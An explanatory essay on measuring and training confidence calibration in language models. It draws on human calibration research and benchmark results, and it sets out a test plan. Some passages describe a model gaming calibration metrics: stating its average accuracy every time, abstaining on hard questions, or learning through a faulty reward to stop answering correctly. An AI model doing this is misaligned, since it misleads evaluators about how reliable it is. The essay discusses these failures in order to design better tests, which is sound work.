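### What "likely" means

People and chatbots usually express confidence in words, and listeners disagree about what the words mean. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) therefore represent each phrase as a spread of probabilities rather than a single number. For example, "maybe" could be a spread centred on 50%. For radiology, they took the spreads from a survey of how radiologists understand common phrases.

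The researchers then compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports with reports on CT scans of the same patients. They treated the CT reports as the correct answers because CT scans show more detail. Their method calculates which phrases a radiologist should use more or less often. For example, it might advise replacing 30% of uses of "likely" with "maybe". It can also adjust the phrases a language model uses, without retraining the model.

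Such advice is easy to understand, but it leaves out which 30% to change. Suppose that "likely" means 75% on average and "maybe" means 50%, and that scans confirm 67.5% of the findings a radiologist calls likely. Changing 30% of them at random brings average confidence down to exactly 67.5%. But scans will still confirm only 67.5% of the findings that keep the word "likely", so that word is as overconfident as before. The radiologist would do better to downgrade the least certain findings, which takes discrimination as well as a rule about words. (Deciding that "likely" now means 67.5% would also work, provided that every doctor who reads the reports knows about the change.)

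### When later rewards favour another tone

Good calibration is unlikely to last if later rewards favour a different tone, and this is the lesson from human training that applies most directly to language models. An analyst who leaves a calibration course and returns to managers who punish bold mistakes has good reason to hedge again. A model that has learned to state moderate confidence may then go through preference training with raters who like firm answers, or through RLVR, which harms calibration by rewarding only correctness. The analyst would end up expressing too little confidence and the model too much, because their audiences punish different things.

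This is still an inference for models, because none of the studies above trained a model to be calibrated, put it through ordinary preference training and then measured how much of the improvement remained. Some of the improvement would probably be lost, since Moon found a rise in overconfidence, and the model that Moon trained to follow thresholds stopped abstaining when the prompt contained one extra line.

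A person who hedges at work can still speak frankly to a friend, but further training changes the parameters that produce all of a model's answers. Developers would therefore be wise to keep a calibration reward in the last stage of training, and to tell raters which answers are right before asking which they prefer.

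## How to test whether calibration training worked

A model's calibration error can fall after training even if its confidence ratings have become no more useful. The model may have learned to state its average accuracy every time, or lower ratings may happen to fit the test questions better. Experimenters who trained people ran into many of the same problems, and their designs, including the flawed ones, show how to test a model properly.

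### Weaknesses of expected calibration error

A model gets a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) if it states its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as Wang and colleagues note. Training can unintentionally teach a model to do this when the questions are all about equally hard, because the model then needs to learn little more than that one number.

The Brier score provides a simple check. A model that is right a share $\bar y$ of the time and always states $\bar y$ as its confidence has a Brier score of $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, which is 0.21 at 70% accuracy. A trained model with the same accuracy should score clearly below 0.21. If it doesn't, its varied percentages are no better than stating 70% every time, even if its ECE is low.

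ECE also depends on the number of groups and the number of answers in each. Even a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE above zero, because the share of right answers in each group varies by chance, and gaps between confidence and accuracy don't cancel when they go in opposite directions. For a group of $n$ answers at confidence $p$, the expected gap from chance alone is about $0.8\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The table shows the ECE this produces for a perfectly calibrated model with confidence around 75% and groups of equal size.

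| Answers | 2 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Even a perfectly calibrated model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08 on 200 questions by chance. To find the ECE that perfect calibration would produce on a particular test, a researcher can simulate right and wrong answers many times, using the model's confidence ratings as the probabilities of being right, and calculate ECE each time.

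Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a model's "80%" answers are right 70% of the time in law and 90% of the time in trivia, they can look perfectly calibrated when pooled. Pooling hid opposite errors among Kelly and Mandel's analysts too, so researchers should report results for each subject and format separately.

Researchers should also report AUROC and accuracy. AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Accuracy is needed to check whether calibration improved only because the model got more questions right, or whether a faulty reward taught it to stop trying to answer correctly.

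### How much of the hard–easy effect comes from the test

A good test includes both easy and hard questions, but the results are difficult to interpret without knowing why people and models look overconfident on the hard ones. Psychologists have argued since the early 1990s about how much of this hard–easy effect comes from the person making the judgments and how much from the test.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, blamed the choice of questions for poor calibration. They argued that people judge which of two German cities is larger from clues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. Among pairs of large West German cities where only one had such a team in the 1988–89 season, the city with the team was larger 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this from experience can say "91%" and be calibrated on such pairs drawn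 at random. But quiz writers like questions on which the usual clues mislead. For example, almost everyone wrongly thinks New York is farther north than Rome. Lichtenstein and colleagues had already warned that perfect calibration is impossible on "deceptive" questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia.

Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 pairs of cities. The pairs came from a random sample of 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants.

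| | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| Random pairs of cities | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |

Overconfidence disappeared on the random questions. But these were also much easier, so Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that the hard–easy effect could explain the whole difference. When Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, overconfidence returned. This rules out the subject matter as the cause, but it doesn't show whether selection or difficulty was responsible, because picking hard questions is a form of selection.

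In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) compared results from 95 groups of people who answered selected questions and 35 who answered randomly drawn ones. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds of question, but people got 64% of the selected questions and 72% of the random ones right, so they were overconfident by 9 points and 1 point respectively. Among hard sets matched at 65% right, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random ones. Selection therefore matters even when difficulty is equal, but it doesn't explain all of the overconfidence. Harvey (1997), reviewing the debate, also concluded that some overconfidence remains on representative questions.

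Juslin and colleagues argued that much of the remaining hard–easy effect comes from how confidence is measured. On a scale from 50% to 100%, people who are certain can only misreport their confidence as too low, and people who are guessing can only misreport it as too high. Ratings therefore move toward the middle, which looks like overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

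Chance errors in accuracy have a similar effect, because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy. Someone whose true accuracy and confidence are both 75% will look overconfident on a quiz where they happen to get 70% right, and the quiz will look hard. If they happen to get 80% right, the opposite happens. When Juslin and colleagues corrected data from their own laboratory for both problems, the hard–easy effect almost vanished.

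Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that random error can also make the same judgments look overconfident or underconfident, depending on the analysis. Suppose every answer has a 70% chance of being right, and a judge senses this but, because of random error, writes 50%, 70% or 90%. The answers rated at 90% are right only 70% of the time, which looks like overconfidence. Grouping answers by their true chance of being right can instead make a judge look underconfident. Answers with a 95% chance tend to get ratings that average below 95%, because a rating can fall much further below 95% than above it.

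Harvey objected that people who attribute overconfidence to random error are using the word for something other than what psychologists had set out to explain. The cause of a language model's error doesn't matter to a user who reads "90%" on an answer with a 70% chance of being right, but it does affect the remedy. Averaging several of the model's ratings of the same answer will help if they scatter at random, but not if they are all too high, in which case the model needs correction.

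To measure how a model responds to difficulty, researchers should sort questions into easy and hard using answers from other models or a separate set of answers from the same model. If they sort by the same answers they are scoring, chance alone will produce some of the hard–easy effect.

### Benchmarks made of questions that models fail

Some developers of AI benchmarks select difficult questions on purpose. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, built with the Center for AI Safety, is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Its developers received more than 70,000 submissions and considered only those that stumped several leading models, which left about 13,000 for human reviewers. (On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do no better than chance.)

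Keeping only the questions that an older model got wrong can make a calibrated model look overconfident. For example, a new model might answer 1,000 ordinary questions with perfect calibration, but the benchmark's developers keep only the 400 that the older model got wrong.

| New model's confidence | All questions | New model right | Questions kept | New model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 540 (90%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
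| 50% | 400 | 200 (50%) | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 400 | 170 (42.5%) |

On all 1,000 questions, the new model's average confidence and accuracy are both 74%. On the benchmark, its average confidence is 60% but its accuracy is 42.5%, so it looks 17.5 points overconfident. Its AUROC also falls from 0.75 to 0.54, even though its answers and ratings haven't changed. This happens because the two models tend to miss the same questions. If the older model's failures were unrelated to the new model's, the new model would still get 90% and 50% of the kept questions in the two rows right.

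A developer who tested only on a benchmark of this kind could also conclude that training had worked when it had made calibration worse on ordinary questions. Taking 17.5 points off every rating would lower the new model's ECE on the benchmark from 0.175 to about 0.11, but raise it from zero to 0.175 on ordinary questions.

People who know that a quiz is tricky can adjust their estimates of how well they did. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked students how many questions in each block of 50 they had answered correctly. On the general-knowledge questions, these estimates were only about one too low on average, even though the students' confidence in individual answers was far too high. On the random city pairs, the estimates were about nine too low, perhaps because students expected the usual trick questions. Researchers could ask a model for its confidence in each answer and for the number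 it thinks it got right, and tell it how they chose the questions.

### Calibration figures for current models

*Humanity's Last Exam* is one of the few prominent benchmarks that publish a calibration error for many models. Each model gives an answer and a percentage, and Scale Labs calculates the root-mean-square error:

$$\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar p_b-\bar y_b\right)^2}$$

The symbols are the same as for ECE. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so for the same groups this error is never smaller than ECE. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's figures as of 1 May 2026. The last column gives a rough calculation of the error if the model had said "100%" every time.

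| Model, 1 May 2026 | Share right | Calibration error (points) | Error at constant 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 76 |

Gemini's calibration error was close to that of a model that always reports 100% confidence, while GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 gave clearly more cautious estimates. When the benchmark appeared in early 2025, models got less than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80 points. Much of the drop in calibration error since then could come from higher accuracy alone. If a model always reported 100% confidence, its error would drop from 95 to 54 points as its accuracy rose from 5% to 46%.

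Filtering probably inflates all of these errors, but it can't easily explain the differences between models with similar accuracy. After an update on 17 September 2026, the second-ranked entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard had 46.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 20 points. Gemini's error was 51 points at almost the same accuracy. A model could still get an error of 20 by giving every answer a similar, moderate confidence rating, and the leaderboard doesn't report AUROC, which would reveal this.

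The choice of questions can affect whether a model appears overconfident or underconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in the ConfidenceBench tests, but on *Humanity's Last Exam* it got 34% right with a calibration error of 46 points, according to figures of 18 February 2026 in an earlier version of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. An error that large at such low accuracy is almost certainly overconfidence. The settings may have differed, but a developer who had seen only one result could easily have trained the model in the wrong direction.

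Mistakes in the answer key make a model look more overconfident, because the grader marks some right answers wrong. According to the same article, a July 2025 investigation by FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The benchmark's team partly replicated this finding and has since released a version it keeps revising.

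A system card, the report a developer publishes about its tests of a model, can show that the model makes few false statements without showing whether its "70%" answers are right 70% of the time. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests for false statements about facts and about material the user has supplied. The model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure. The card counts calibration as part of honesty, in the sense of expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low.

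### Comparing models with people on the same questions

People's results on the same questions can show whether a test is unusually misleading. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on 243 questions, each with at least five sentences of clues that get easier. One question begins with an artist who used DNA from a man's relative to clone part of the man's body, and ends by asking for a Dutch painter's portraits of himself with a bandaged ear. GPT-4o answered "Rodin statues" after an early clue and lost 5 points, while a human team waited, answered correctly and earned 10.

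In 93 live matches, 17 teams of experienced trivia players competed against GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7b-Instruct. The first side to buzz could answer. People did not state percentages, so a buzz served as their sign of confidence. In a separate survey, 15 players wrote down a guess after every clue and said whether they would buzz. This showed how often people trusted their correct and incorrect guesses.

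On most questions, people were more than 50% likely to buzz when their guess was right, while the models stayed below 45%. The models were usually more likely than people to buzz when wrong. As more clues appeared, people became more likely to buzz on right guesses and models became less likely to. The two GPT-4 models were more accurate than three-quarters of the players for most of each question, yet those players still typically had a better balance of right and wrong buzzes, so their advantage came from knowing when to answer. People varied widely, however, and only the stronger players clearly beat the best models.

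The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Writers revised each question until GPT-3.5 failed on all but the last one or two sentences, and the researchers encouraged clues that drew confident wrong answers from it. They did not filter the questions against people this way, and GPT-4 may share some of GPT-3.5's mistakes. The researchers also set each model's threshold for buzzing on older questions that were not written to defeat models, so the models may have buzzed too readily on the new ones. All the models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026.

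Sung and colleagues also propose a measure, CalScore, that gives more weight to a model's answers when few people got the question right. This is sensible because people are less likely to notice an error on a question they can't answer themselves. But CalScore is not a proper scoring rule. For each clue, it multiplies the model's confidence by +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.28 at 70% confidence and 0.40 at 100%, so training a model on CalScore would teach it to overstate its confidence. The Brier scores in the same study are easier to interpret. The lowest (best) was 0.266, for GPT-4o's stated confidence, so every model did worse than it would have with a constant confidence of 50%, which scores 0.25.

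This format is worth copying because each series of clues varies the difficulty while keeping the subject and answer the same. Researchers can then check whether a model's confidence rises as the clues get easier.

### Comparison models and new tasks

Comparing a model before and after training can't show what caused the change, because the model also got extra practice on the questions. The Dutch weather forecasters' improvement was hard to explain for a similar reason, because they had gained an extra year of experience. A developer can control for practice by training a second copy on the same questions for the same number of steps, but with no confidence signal. For RLCR, the second copy is trained with RLVR. All copies should get the same prompt, a precaution Lichtenstein and Fischhoff didn't take in their retest.

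A third copy of the model would help show whether training taught the model to judge its own answers or only to give lower confidence ratings. The developer trains this copy on shuffled confidence targets, so each answer is paired with another answer's target. In reinforcement learning, the developer instead scores the model's confidence against the outcome of an unrelated answer. This copy can learn how high its ratings should be on average, but not which answers deserve high ratings. If it does as well as the copy trained on the real targets, the training has taught the model nothing about individual answers.

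The test also needs a task on which the model starts out underconfident, like the true/false statements that showed the limits of the analysts' course. Such a task may be hard to find for models that nearly always state high confidence. A developer could instead fine-tune a copy of the model to state confidence 20 points lower than its accuracy warrants, then give that copy the calibration training. If the training works, the copy's stated confidence should rise.

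To test transfer, the developer should hold out whole subjects, because a model can do well on new questions from a trained subject by learning how often it is right in that subject. The developer should hold out a question format in a separate test, so that a failure has only one possible cause. Several smaller held-out subjects are better than one large one. As Kadane and Lichtenstein's work on dependent events implies, a model that misjudges a subject can be wrong in the same direction on all of it, and more questions from that subject won't average the error away.

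Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested people months after training to see whether the improvement lasted. A model's parameters don't change between rounds of training, so the useful time to retest it is after the next round. Without that retest, a developer may release a model without knowing that later training undid its calibration.

### A test plan

1. **Choose the questions.** Define eight subjects and draw 500 questions at random from each, which measures accuracy to within about 2 points and AUROC to within about 0.02. Include subjects on which the model is usually right and ones on which it is usually wrong. Report any benchmark built from models' failures separately.
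2. **Set material aside.** Before training, reserve four subjects and one question format. Use other models' answers to sort all the questions by difficulty.
3. **Train three copies.** Give them the same questions and number of steps, with real, shuffled or no confidence signals. Repeat each training run three times to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. **Add an underconfident task.** Use an existing one, or fine-tune a copy to give ratings that are too low.
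5. **Test every copy with the same prompt.** Require an answer and a percentage for every question, so that a model can't improve its results by declining the hard ones. Test separately whether it abstains sensibly when wrong answers carry a penalty.
6. **Report results by subject and format.** Give accuracy, average confidence, Brier score, AUROC and ECE, along with the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance.
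7. **Define success in advance.** On the reserved subjects, the copy with real signals should have a better Brier score and AUROC than the shuffled copy, and lose no more than 2 points of accuracy compared with the copy that had no confidence signal. Its confidence should rise where it started too low, and differ more between easy and hard questions than it did before training.
8. **Test again after further training.** Put all three copies through the next planned stage and repeat the test with fresh questions.
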